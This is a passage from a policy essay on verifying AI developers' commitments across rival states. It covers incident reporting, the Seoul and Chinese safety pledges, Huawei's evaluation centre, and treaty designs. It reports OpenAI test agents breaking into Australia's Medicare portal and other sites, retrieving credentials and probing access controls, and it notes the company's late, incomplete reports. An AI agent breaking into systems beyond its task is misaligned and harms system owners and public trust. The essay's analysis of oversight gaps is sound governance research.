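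WADA could have known much sooner. Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for RUSADA, began writing to the agency in 2010 and by his own account sent about 200 emails and 50 letters over three years. WADA had no power at the time to open its own investigations, and Stepanov eventually took his evidence to a German journalist. An AI agency that invited whistleblower reports but could not act on them would have the same problem.

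### The Medicare portal

OpenAI, which no ministry controls, was also slow to report a breach. In June 2026 the company was testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release. One task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). When the model, working as an agent, could not find the data, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

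Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. The dates below are in Australian time, so the breach falls on 19 June (18 June in the United States).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
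| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have learned of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has made the breach public | 97 |

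OpenAI did not know about the breach for most of the period before its email. It discovered the breach while reviewing old test records, a review it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July. A duty to report within 48 hours of discovery would have brought the report forward by about four weeks, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. OpenAI now claims that its monitoring would catch such activity and alert staff (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

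OpenAI said it took four weeks to notify the government after the discovery because it wanted to give a full account. It then sent its email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Services Australia's staff did not see it for nearly 36 hours, and other parts of the government waited much longer. Even a promptly sent report can reach officials late if the recipient has no procedure for passing it on.

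The delayed account was also unreliable. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials. Its later statement, which IT-Online reproduces, lists credentials, internal files and statistics as retrieved by the model, but not patients' records. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, but Services Australia had begun its own investigation with incomplete information. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September, according to WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

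OpenAI also chose what to report, and left out its agents' activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare because it "seemed consistent with public access" (quoted in Smalley and Greig). But the agents had tried to get past the institute's access controls and failed. A developer might reasonably treat a failed attempt as harmless, but an agency that wanted to know how the models behave would probably want to hear about it.

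There is no public evidence that OpenAI told the US government about the Medicare breach before Albanese announced it in New York on 23 September, local time. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, drawing on the New York Times, reports that OpenAI notified several US agencies "in recent weeks" about separate incidents on the agencies' websites, but it gives no dates and does not mention any notice to those agencies about Medicare. The voluntary US arrangement of June 2026 did not substitute for notifying the government of the breach, because it gives officials access to models before release and OpenAI never meant to release the model involved in the breach.

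If an AI treaty had required the relay route, OpenAI would have had to tell the US government first. Senior officials might have heard sooner than they did through an email to a public inbox. But the US government could also have decided when an ally learned that an American company's agent had broken into its systems.

Australia had no second report to compare with OpenAI's. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the country's own systems had not detected the intrusion, and that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it might never have come to light without the company's email. In one of the American cases, however, outside researchers at Transluce, an AI security firm, reported while OpenAI was still investigating that an OpenAI agent had tried and failed to hack the US Education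 Department's website.

Kwon told the hearing that it was better to report early with partial information. OpenAI seems to have acted on this. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours. By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of cybersecurity incidents involving its agents.

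A state laboratory would have had more reason than OpenAI not to report the breach. If a Chinese ministry's AI agent had entered the Medicare portal, Australia would probably have suspected espionage, and by reporting it the ministry would have admitted to an act that international law attributes to China. OpenAI also took a legal risk by reporting, because Australian officials are considering whether the breach was a crime, but it did not need the US government's approval to send the email.

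Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Such a law would have some force against a company that sells its products in Australia, but a foreign ministry's laboratory may have no customers there and could claim immunity if Australia tried to enforce the duty in court.

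## Whether rivals can trust what these developers promise

Reports and inspections mostly cover what a developer has already done, but some of the most important commitments concern the future, such as a promise to stop training a model that turns out to be too dangerous. A rival government has to decide whether to rely on such a promise before there is anything to check. *Trust* here means a rival's reasoned confidence that whoever made a commitment will keep it. In this sense, a government can trust even an adversary if that adversary would lose heavily by cheating.

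A state that controls an AI developer can order it to keep promises it is reluctant to keep, which makes those promises easier to carry out. But rivals learn less from the promises, because the state can also order the developer to break them in secret.

### What control does to a promise

A private laboratory that promises to limit its training runs can face pressure to break that promise from investors who want returns and competitors who may have promised nothing. Its next chief executive can also drop the policy. A government that wants the limit kept can enforce it by withholding licences, punishing managers or, at a state-owned developer, replacing them. Chinese officials undid the sale of Manus after it had closed, so they could presumably enforce a limit on any training run they knew about.

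On the other hand, a rival learns more from a promise if the developer was free to refuse, because a promise from a laboratory that always obeys the state shows only what the state wants it to promise. The rival can also expect some resistance from an independent developer if its government later asks it to cheat. Anthropic, for example, resisted the Pentagon over contract terms.

A simple model shows when control helps. Let *f* be the rival's confidence that the developer, left to itself, would keep the promise. Let *s* be its confidence that the state wants the promise kept, and *c* the chance that the state gets its way if the two disagree. Then:

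confidence that the developer will keep the promise = (1 − c) × f + c × s

The table assumes that the rival has 60% confidence in the developer itself.

| Chance that the state gets its way | Rival has 30% confidence in the state | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 60% | 63% |
| 50% | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| 90% | 33% | 60% | 87% |

State control of a developer raises a rival's confidence only if the rival trusts the state more than the developer, which may depend on the promise. Most governments have their own reasons to stop terrorists from using a model to help build a biological weapon, so the developer is more likely to cheat, by neglecting safeguards to save money. But a limit on the size of training runs restrains the state's own power, and the government may gain most from secretly breaking it. A rival could therefore reasonably trust a state laboratory more than a private one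 on safeguards against terrorists, but less on training limits.

The model also assumes that a state can force a breach as easily as it can prevent one. In practice, a state can enforce a promise openly, but a secret breach requires everyone who knows about it to stay quiet. If the state could make an unwilling developer comply 90% of the time but could arrange a secret breach only 30% of the time, a rival with 60% confidence in the developer and 50% in the state would have 69% confidence in the promise. If the state could also arrange a secret breach 90% of the time, the rival's confidence in the promise would fall to 51%.

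Independent courts and whistleblower protections make secret breaches harder to arrange, which makes a government's promises more credible abroad. Biopreparat's employees kept its weapons work secret for more than fifteen years, which is a reason to assume that some states can arrange a secret breach fairly easily.

### What developers promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to a set of voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Zhipu, as well as G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, each of them undertook to:

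- set thresholds at which the risks from a model would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them
- decide in advance what it would do if a model reached a threshold
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds
- publish a safety framework describing all this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The commitments include no inspections or penalties. Signatories can also withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, but they should still share those details with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments". Beijing could therefore receive a full account from Zhipu, and Washington one from OpenAI, while each saw only the public version from the other's company.

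A foreign government can at least check whether the frameworks exist. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which shows that ten of the original 16 signatories had published one by December 2025. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower. Zhipu, the Technology Innovation Institute, Inflection AI and the French developer Mistral had published nothing. MiniMax and 01.AI, two Chinese developers that joined after the summit, had also published nothing.

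State ties alone don't explain who published a framework. G42 did and the Technology Innovation Institute did not, although both have close ties to the same government. But none of the three Chinese signatories published one, and Zhipu still had not by June 2026, when researchers finished collecting evidence for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, found no published framework from Alibaba's cloud business or DeepSeek either. It advised Zhipu, Alibaba's cloud business and DeepSeek to stop simply deferring to government guidance, which it described as "complete passivity" towards the gravest risks.

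The institute's letter grades (D- for Zhipu and Alibaba, F for DeepSeek) are weaker evidence than the missing documents, because the grades partly reflect whether a company answered the institute's own survey and endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed the Seoul commitments, so of the three, only Zhipu had failed to do what it promised.

Publishing a safety framework does little to show rivals whether they can trust a developer's promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the frameworks of twelve developers and concluded that the wording is often too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. In its assessment, a company that copied the best practice from every competitor would score only 54%, three times the median.

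Some developers have also changed what they promised. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approach dangerous thresholds, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text lets companies revise their approach if they publicly explain why. But continuing because a competitor has done so is hard to reconcile with a commitment not to build a model whose risks the developer cannot control.

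Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. Neither has offered to go first. Rivals can rely very little on such a pledge, because each side can wait for the other. These companies are independent enough to resist a government that wants them to cheat, but they weakened their promises because of competition, without any state ordering them to.

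### The Chinese industry pledges

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) traces the commitments to the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium China's industry ministry guides. A think tank under the same ministry announced the commitments.

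Much of the Chinese document resembles the Seoul text, and some of the wording is identical. The companies promised to test their models for severe threats by attacking them as an adversary would, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and set up internal bodies responsible for security. The Chinese document has fuller requirements for protecting data and critical infrastructure and a line on safety measures for open-source models, while the Seoul text focuses on thresholds that developers must not cross. Singer suggests that such thresholds might have seemed too restrictive when Beijing, after its crackdown on technology companies, wanted to show that it welcomed AI.

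The ministry's backing makes the Chinese pledges more likely to become law. In 2019 and 2020 the alliance's working groups produced recommendations and a joint pledge on industry self-discipline. These became a basis for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The American developers' pledges have no comparable path to becoming law, at least while the US government prefers voluntary arrangements.

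A foreign government should still give different parts of the Chinese text different weight. Beijing has its own reasons for wanting companies to protect data and infrastructure, so a promise to do so is fairly believable, and the state can enforce it. Foreign governments would care more about a promise to abandon a dangerous model, but that part of the Seoul commitments has the weakest counterpart in the Chinese text. A rival cannot count on the ministry to enforce a limit the companies have not accepted.

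Shortly before the Paris summit, Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments and publish frameworks, so that industry could build some agreement while governments could not. MiniMax and 01.AI did sign, but they published no frameworks, so their signatures added little that a foreign government could check. Internal testing is even harder to confirm. DeepSeek may test its models thoroughly without saying much about it, or it may hardly test them. A government that wanted to find out could use the pledges as a list of questions for the company, which is probably their main value abroad for now.

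### How each government reads the other's oversight

A government must supervise its developers to make them keep safety promises, but a rival may see that supervision as preparation for war. The Cairo Review describes this as the greatest danger in the growth of state control over AI laboratories. In its account, Chinese analysts saw the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, and the presence of the company's engineers inside the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington will put national security ahead of a private company's values. American analysts see China's steering of its laboratories as nationalisation in all but name.

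The restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 illustrates the problem. In June 2026, days after the model's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it under an export-control directive. According to Anthropic, officials believed that users had found a way around the model's safeguards. The order is consistent with ordinary caution, which is how an American official may have seen it, but a Chinese official could reasonably have seen a security state deciding who may use a private company's product, and the order is consistent with that too.

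Early access to models is just as ambiguous. The American arrangement of June 2026 lets officials test a model for dangers before release, but the testing is classified, and the officials may work alongside agencies that want to use the model against China. Access that makes a safety promise easier to enforce also gives the military and intelligence services an early look at the model. The Cairo Review doubts that the tests should stay classified as AI systems come closer to improving themselves, and warns that misunderstanding will grow on both sides without an agreement with China.

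Public statements by the laboratories' leaders can add to the suspicion. They have compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons, and Amodei argues that democracies should keep their advantage over authoritarian rivals. The Cairo Review points out that if Beijing already thinks the American government and its laboratories are closely linked, it may take such remarks as statements of official intent. A stronger case that AI is dangerous also strengthens the case in Washington for denying chips to China, and Beijing may then conclude that safety standards are another way to hold it back.

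There is good evidence for the American half of this account. Nye and Sun's argument about "proactive alignment" is close to the view the essay attributes to American analysts, and the Pentagon has put several Chinese technology companies on its list of firms with likely military ties. The Chinese half is less certain, because The Cairo Review does not name or quote the Chinese analysts it describes. China's internet regulator investigated DeepSeek and Moonshot after learning that they might have sent sensitive data to Anthropic, which fits the account. But a regulator would probably object to such leaks whatever it thought of Anthropic's links to the US government.

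Beijing may also be partly right. If the National Security Agency is using an Anthropic model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, as reports in June suggested, then the company's technology does serve an intelligence agency. Beijing would still be wrong to assume that every act of oversight is for intelligence work.

The companies' denials do little to reassure rivals. Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu reject American claims that they have military ties, and they may be telling the truth, but a company with a secret contract would say the same. American developers cannot always give assurances either. According to the Future of Life Institute, Amodei was asked about Anthropic's possible role in an American strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, and he conceded that he did not know how the military had used Claude.

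The Chinese and American systems differ in ways that matter for trust. China already supervises its laboratories closely, and the main risk there, according to The Cairo Review, is that officials will gradually steer them too much. The Cairo Review argues that soft nationalisation is already under way in the United States. The main risk it identifies there is that laboratories will keep too much autonomy until a crisis forces a rushed and legally improvised intervention. An American laboratory's promise could therefore mean something different after a crisis than it did before. Official Chinese statements on military AI also give the state the final say and do not let a private company veto a use, whereas Anthropic refused two uses and went to court.

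Because American courts are more open, Chinese officials can judge American developers' promises better than American officials can judge Chinese developers' promises. Chinese officials can read the Pentagon's internal memos about Anthropic in a published court order. American officials have nothing similar on Zhipu or DeepSeek and must rely more on intelligence and guesswork, so they have more reason to assume the worst.

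### Huawei's evaluation centre in Banbury

Britain spent a decade examining the products of Huawei, a Chinese company that it did not fully trust but whose equipment its telephone networks used. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between the company and the government. Huawei's British subsidiary owned it, but the centre's staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

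In 2013 a parliamentary committee asked whether the centre could be independent of Huawei's headquarters. It recommended that the staff work for GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, or at least that the government oversee the centre more closely, according to the UK government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). An oversight board began work the following year. From 2016 its chair was the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, and its deputy chair was a Huawei executive. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year.

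The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes how the examinations worked:

1. The network operators, the NCSC and the centre agreed which products to examine, and the NCSC approved the programme.
2. Huawei supplied the equipment and its source code, the instructions that its engineers had written.
3. The centre's staff, 38 people at the end of 2018, looked for weaknesses in the products.
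4. They reported what they found to the operators, the NCSC and Huawei's engineers, who were supposed to fix the problems.

The board's *2016 Annual Report* concluded that the arrangement dealt with the risks to national security, but its *2017 Annual Report* offered "only limited assurance".

| Period | Board's conclusion | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | Risks sufficiently mitigated | The centre had met its obligations |
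| 2017–18 | Only limited assurance | The centre had found new risks in British networks |
| 2018 | Only limited assurance | 39 product evaluations, and several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues |
| 2020 | No overall improvement in software quality | Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the centre reported that year |

One problem was that the centre could not confirm that the software in use came from the code it read. Engineers "build" source code into the files that equipment runs. If the centre could repeat Huawei's build and get an equivalent file, it would know that it had examined the right code. But Huawei's engineers used outdated tools, some of which could give different results each time, and machines that still held material from earlier builds. Scher and Thiergart describe the same task for AI, which is to check that the model under test is the model in use.

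By the end of 2020 Huawei had supplied eight builds that met the NCSC's requirements for linking code to products, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). Even a perfect match between the code and the products would have shown only that HCSEC had reviewed the right code, not that the code was good.

The centre could measure Huawei's competence far better than it could predict Beijing's intentions, which worried many politicians. The NCSC found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering but did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. A hostile government's spies could still exploit such defects without the company's cooperation. And a clean examination of the current version would be no protection if Beijing ordered Huawei to add something harmful to a future update.

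American sanctions did more than any of these findings to end the arrangement that let Huawei keep selling to Britain in return for close examination. The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019. The listing covered Huawei's British subsidiary, and therefore the centre, whose output fell as a result. In an analysis of the sanctions, the NCSC says that in January 2020 it still thought Britain could manage the risk from Huawei's equipment outside the most sensitive parts of the network.

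On 15 May 2020 the United States tightened its rules on foreign goods made with American technology. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre was concerned that it and the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre could no longer give enough assurance about some Huawei products. Two months later, UK ministers banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and ordered operators to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*.

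The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists the sanctions as the first of two likely reasons for the change of policy, so the official explanation may be incomplete. It also says Britain's earlier confidence had helped other undecided European governments justify accepting Huawei. Those governments could reason that if Washington's closest intelligence partner could manage the risk, perhaps they could too. One country's inspections can build trust in other countries, but that trust may weaken when the inspecting country changes its mind.

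The centre carried on after the ban because Huawei equipment remained in British networks. To keep the sanctions from affecting the centre, Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move it into a new company on 1 November 2020, which Huawei still owned indirectly. An international AI agency would be less exposed to sanctions against the developers it inspected if they did not own its inspectorate.

### Whether verification makes trust unnecessary

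Rivals can rely less on promises if inspectors can check what developers do. Britain used Huawei's equipment for years without taking the company's word that it was safe. An evaluation centre examined the equipment, and its knowledge of the flaws helped operators manage them. Verification can also change a government's incentives. Suppose a secret training run is worth 10 units to a state, whether or not others discover it, and discovery would do the state 25 units of harm. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery exceeds 40%, however untrustworthy the state is.

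This is a strong argument for inspections, but rivals that trust each other less need better inspections and are probably less willing to allow them. In the earlier calculation, one clean report from a source that exposed 70% of breaches cut the estimated chance of a breach from 10% to 3.2%. For a more suspicious rival that starts at 40%, a clean result from an equally good inspection would lower the estimate only to about 17%. To lower it to 3.2%, the inspection would have to catch 95% of breaches.

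Inspections also cannot resolve some of a rival's concerns. Military work may be exempt, and a state that complies today can leave the agreement next year with its chips and trained staff still in place. Harack and colleagues expect adequate verification of computing in data centres to take about five years of serious work to achieve. Until then, governments would have to rely on promises for much of what they most want to know.

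The Huawei case adds a practical difficulty, since a third country can disrupt an inspection arrangement that both parties want to keep. If inspectors had approved monitoring equipment for American chips and new US export controls then forced a developer to switch to Huawei chips, the inspectors might have to start over.

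## Treaty designs for developers with mixed control

A treaty can cover developers such as DeepSeek and G42 without settling whether they are arms of their governments. Negotiators could make governments answer for every developer in their countries, or bind developers directly regardless of who owns them. They could also set stricter duties for developers with closer ties to the state, apply the rules to chips and data centres, or have both the government and the developer sign.

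| Design | Who signs | Whom inspectors examine | Who reports | Who answers for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States only | States | National regulators, and developers with the state's consent | Developers to their state, which reports to the agency | The state, whoever owns the developer |
| Developers only | Developers, unless a law binds them without a signature | Developers | Developers | The developer |
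| Graded duties | States | All developers, more closely as state control increases | The developer, its state or both, depending on the grade | The state, unless it shows that the developer acted alone |
| Chips and data centres | States | Data-centre operators | Operators and chipmakers | The operator, and the state where the data centre stands |
| Joint signature | States and developers | Both | Both, separately | Each for its own promises, or both for the whole breach |

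The designs lead to different results when a project changes hands. Suppose a private laboratory tells its government about a training run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, within a treaty limit of 2 × 10²⁶ for any one model. The laboratory has 100,000 chips of the kind in the earlier examples, so the run takes about 43 days. On the last day, the laboratory accepts a contract from the defence ministry, which classifies the project and pays for training to continue on the same chips for another 43 days. Training the finished model has taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, well over the limit, although neither half exceeds it alone.

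### States answer for every developer

In a states-only treaty, each government would promise that nobody on its territory will exceed the limit, so other governments could show a breach without proving that officials had ordered the forbidden run. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 similarly makes states responsible for their national activities in space, whether public agencies or private companies carry them out, and requires states to authorise and supervise the companies. The United States is therefore responsible to other governments for SpaceX's launches as well as NASA's.

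The Treaty of Almelo applies a similar idea to one company with mixed ownership. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed it in 1970 to enrich uranium together in gas centrifuges, which can also produce material for bombs. The British and Dutch states each own a third of the company, Urenco, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, own the rest. A joint committee of the three governments supervises the work and must decide unanimously. Germany has the same vote as the others even though its government owns no shares.

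The treaty's best-known failure involved a firm that Urenco did not own. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for FDO, a private Dutch subcontractor on the centrifuge project. In 1975 he took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, where they became the basis of the country's enrichment programme. The Dutch government had a duty to protect the technology but failed to keep the designs in the country. A government responsible for every AI developer would also need to monitor the developers' contractors and cloud providers.

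The certification scheme that Trager and colleagues propose is also a states-only design. They suggest that states should have to ban imports from uncertified states to be certified themselves. A government that exempted an uncertified partner would then risk losing its own certification. Avoiding enforcement would therefore require governments to act together, which is usually what enforcement itself requires.

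Shipping offers some evidence that this kind of pressure works. The International Maritime Organization audits states but cannot punish them. But if a state falls short of key standards, other countries can detain its ships or refuse them entry to their ports.

The audits of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, may be a better model for state-owned developers. They check whether rules exist and whether authorities carry them out effectively. An AI auditor could ask when the national regulator last refused a request from a state laboratory.

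The main weakness of a treaty that binds only states is that the government accountable for a breach may also control what others learn about it. If a ministry and a laboratory cheat together, the national regulator can certify that both are complying. But such a treaty can still allow international inspectors to visit developers, as the IAEA's inspectors do at Cameco's plant in Canada, so that governments don't have to rely only on one another's word.

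Under a states-only treaty without a military exemption, the state in the test case is in breach whether the laboratory or the ministry was in charge on day 44, because the state promised that no model would exceed the limit.

Trager and colleagues' certification scheme gives the opposite result. It excludes AI built under the state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, which arguably describes the project from day 44. The regulator could report truthfully on only the first half, and the state would keep its certificate.

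Trager and colleagues accept this gap because they expect military arms control to take longer and hope civilian rules will serve as a testing ground for it. They also expected the serious risks to appear first in civilian AI, because private companies did most of the advanced work. This was a reasonable basis for a civilian regime in 2023, but it is weaker now that the same companies supply armies and intelligence agencies.

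Two new international arrangements have only states as members. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the organisation's founders, who include China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the agreement on 16 July in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and to ensure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's account mentions no limits on training, no inspections and no duties for developers, so it describes a forum that could develop into a regime.

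The other arrangement is a dialogue between the United States and China. At their September summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman calling the talks an "intergovernmental dialogue".

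In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to the Chinese account of the meeting cited in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

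Even an incident channel between two governments depends on companies reporting to them. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each country would first need rules requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. He suggests one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. The run in the test case would not meet that trigger, because nothing has gone wrong from the ministry's point of view.

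### Developers are bound whoever owns them

A large market can impose rules on foreign developers that want to sell there, as the European Union does through the AI Act. The act applies to "providers", which include public authorities as well as companies. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to appoint a representative in the EU if they are based outside it.

The European Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, a Commission spokesman said it could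 withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this remark new in connection with specific incidents.

The fines suit companies better than ministries. A state laboratory with no turnover would owe at most €15 million, which most governments could easily pay. Exclusion from the European market would hurt a state enterprise as much as a private competitor if both sell there, but it would not affect a laboratory that sells nothing there.

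The AI Act may also apply too late to enforce a limit on training. In October the Commission confirmed that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents broke into outside systems during tests. Some lawyers argue that the act does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed in general, but said that the act applies once a model escapes from its tests and affects the EU market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that the Commission had so far only requested information and had not found a breach or imposed a penalty. Even on the official's reading, the act would not apply to a model that stayed contained during testing.

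American developers have also made commitments in their own names. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which makes the Grok models) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of control that each company promised to set up:

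1. Internal controls track how models behave during training and use, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An outside auditor assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". At a later meeting, on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, and to aim for a board committee review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The president also signed the accord, but the duties fall on the companies. Foreign governments have no role in it and no right to see an audit.

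Rules that bind only developers work poorly when a government forbids its developer to comply. From day 44 of the test case, the laboratory could commit a crime under domestic law by reporting what an international agency requires. The agency could penalise the laboratory, but the ministry that imposed the secrecy is not bound by the rules.

A defender of the design could argue that the prospect of a penalty would make laboratories think harder before accepting such contracts. The argument is fair for a company like Anthropic, which refused two military uses despite serious consequences, but it has little force for a state-owned developer whose managers cannot refuse.

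The AI Act would not cover the second half of the run as long as the model served only military purposes. If the laboratory later offered the model to European customers, it would have to document how much computing it had used in training. That total would reveal the classified half, though perhaps years after the run.

### Duties that rise with state control

A treaty could also treat developers differently according to their ties to the state. For example, the agency might accept a national regulator's findings about an independent company. If the state had a veto or a board seat, the agency might require separate reports from the state and the developer, as well as international inspections. If the state owned the developer, the treaty could presume that the state was behind any breach. The state could rebut this with evidence, such as board minutes and contracts, that the developer had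 acted alone.

Trade negotiators have already worked out much of the machinery. The Trans-Pacific Partnership contained a chapter on state enterprises, which survives in its successor, the CPTPP, a trade agreement whose members include Japan, Canada and Britain. The chapter, in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, covers mainly commercial enterprises that meet any one of three tests:

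- the government directly owns more than half of the share capital
- it controls more than half of the votes through ownership
- it can appoint a majority of the board.

Each government must publish a list of its state-owned enterprises and update it every year. If another member asks about an enterprise and explains how its activities may affect trade or investment, the government must disclose the combined shares and votes it holds, any special rights, the government titles of officials on the board, and any legal immunities. Similar information would help outsiders understand G42.

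However, members can ask these questions only about government monopolies and enterprises that already count as state-owned. On current evidence, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu would not count. Public research laboratories probably would not either, because their work is not mainly commercial. Canada and Australia do not have to list enterprises owned by their provinces or states, and a similar concession to China would leave out any laboratory owned by a city. An AI treaty should therefore extend these questions to every developer above a computing threshold and use the answers to assign the grade.

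The CPTPP rules also deal with governments that withhold evidence. Once a dispute panel exists, the complaining government has 15 days to send questions and the other side has 30 days to answer. A second round takes up to another 45 days. If a government does not cooperate, the panel should draw adverse inferences, meaning it should assume the missing information would have hurt that government's case. Withholding evidence would carry a risk, as it does in subsidy investigations.

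The test case would strain this timetable, because the ministry needs 43 days to finish the model and a panel might not get its first answers until day 45 of the dispute. The laboratory's grade could also be out of date. The laboratory was an independent company when training began, and if the agency updated its grades once a year, as with the CPTPP lists, the model could be finished before the grade changed. The treaty would need to grade projects as well as companies. It could then presume that the state was responsible for the classified half. The ministry would have to open secret files to prove otherwise, and most ministries would probably rather accept responsibility.

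China would have reason to reject graded duties because its developers would often receive stricter grades than their American rivals, and the design could look like a way to inspect China more closely under a neutral name. Negotiators could partly meet this concern by counting defence contracts and security clearances as ties to the state, which would give several American laboratories stricter grades. They could also make clear that a strict grade leads to closer inspection but does not imply guilt.

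A harder problem is that graded duties would give governments a reason to replace visible ties with hidden ones. A city fund could sell its golden share while officials kept giving instructions by telephone. Disclosure rules cannot reveal those calls, so graded duties would work best where the state's influence depends on formal rights, and much of the Chinese state's influence does not.

### Rules for chips and data centres

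If a treaty bases its duties on computing equipment, the agency does not need to know who controls a developer. Trager and colleagues suggest that governments explore a registry of the owners of specialised AI chips, with a unique identifier for each chip. The treaty could build on this by requiring chipmakers to register what they sell and data-centre operators to report what they install. Inspectors would compare the two sets of records and monitor how much computing each site performs.

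This design handles the test case well. The laboratory's chips stay in the same building after day 43, so the monitoring equipment records 3 × 10²⁶ operations regardless of who is paying. If the ministry switches the equipment off, the agency loses the ability to monitor 100,000 chips at once. Inspectors would not know what the chips were doing, but they would know when and where monitoring stopped and how many chips were involved. A military exemption would weaken the design unless the state still had to report how many chips it was withdrawing.

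The ministry could instead copy the half-trained model onto a few storage drives and finish training it at a secret site. With 10,000 unregistered chips, the second half of the training would take about 434 days instead of 43. Unless the state had a very large hidden stock of chips, a registry would make this evasion much slower, though it would not prevent it.

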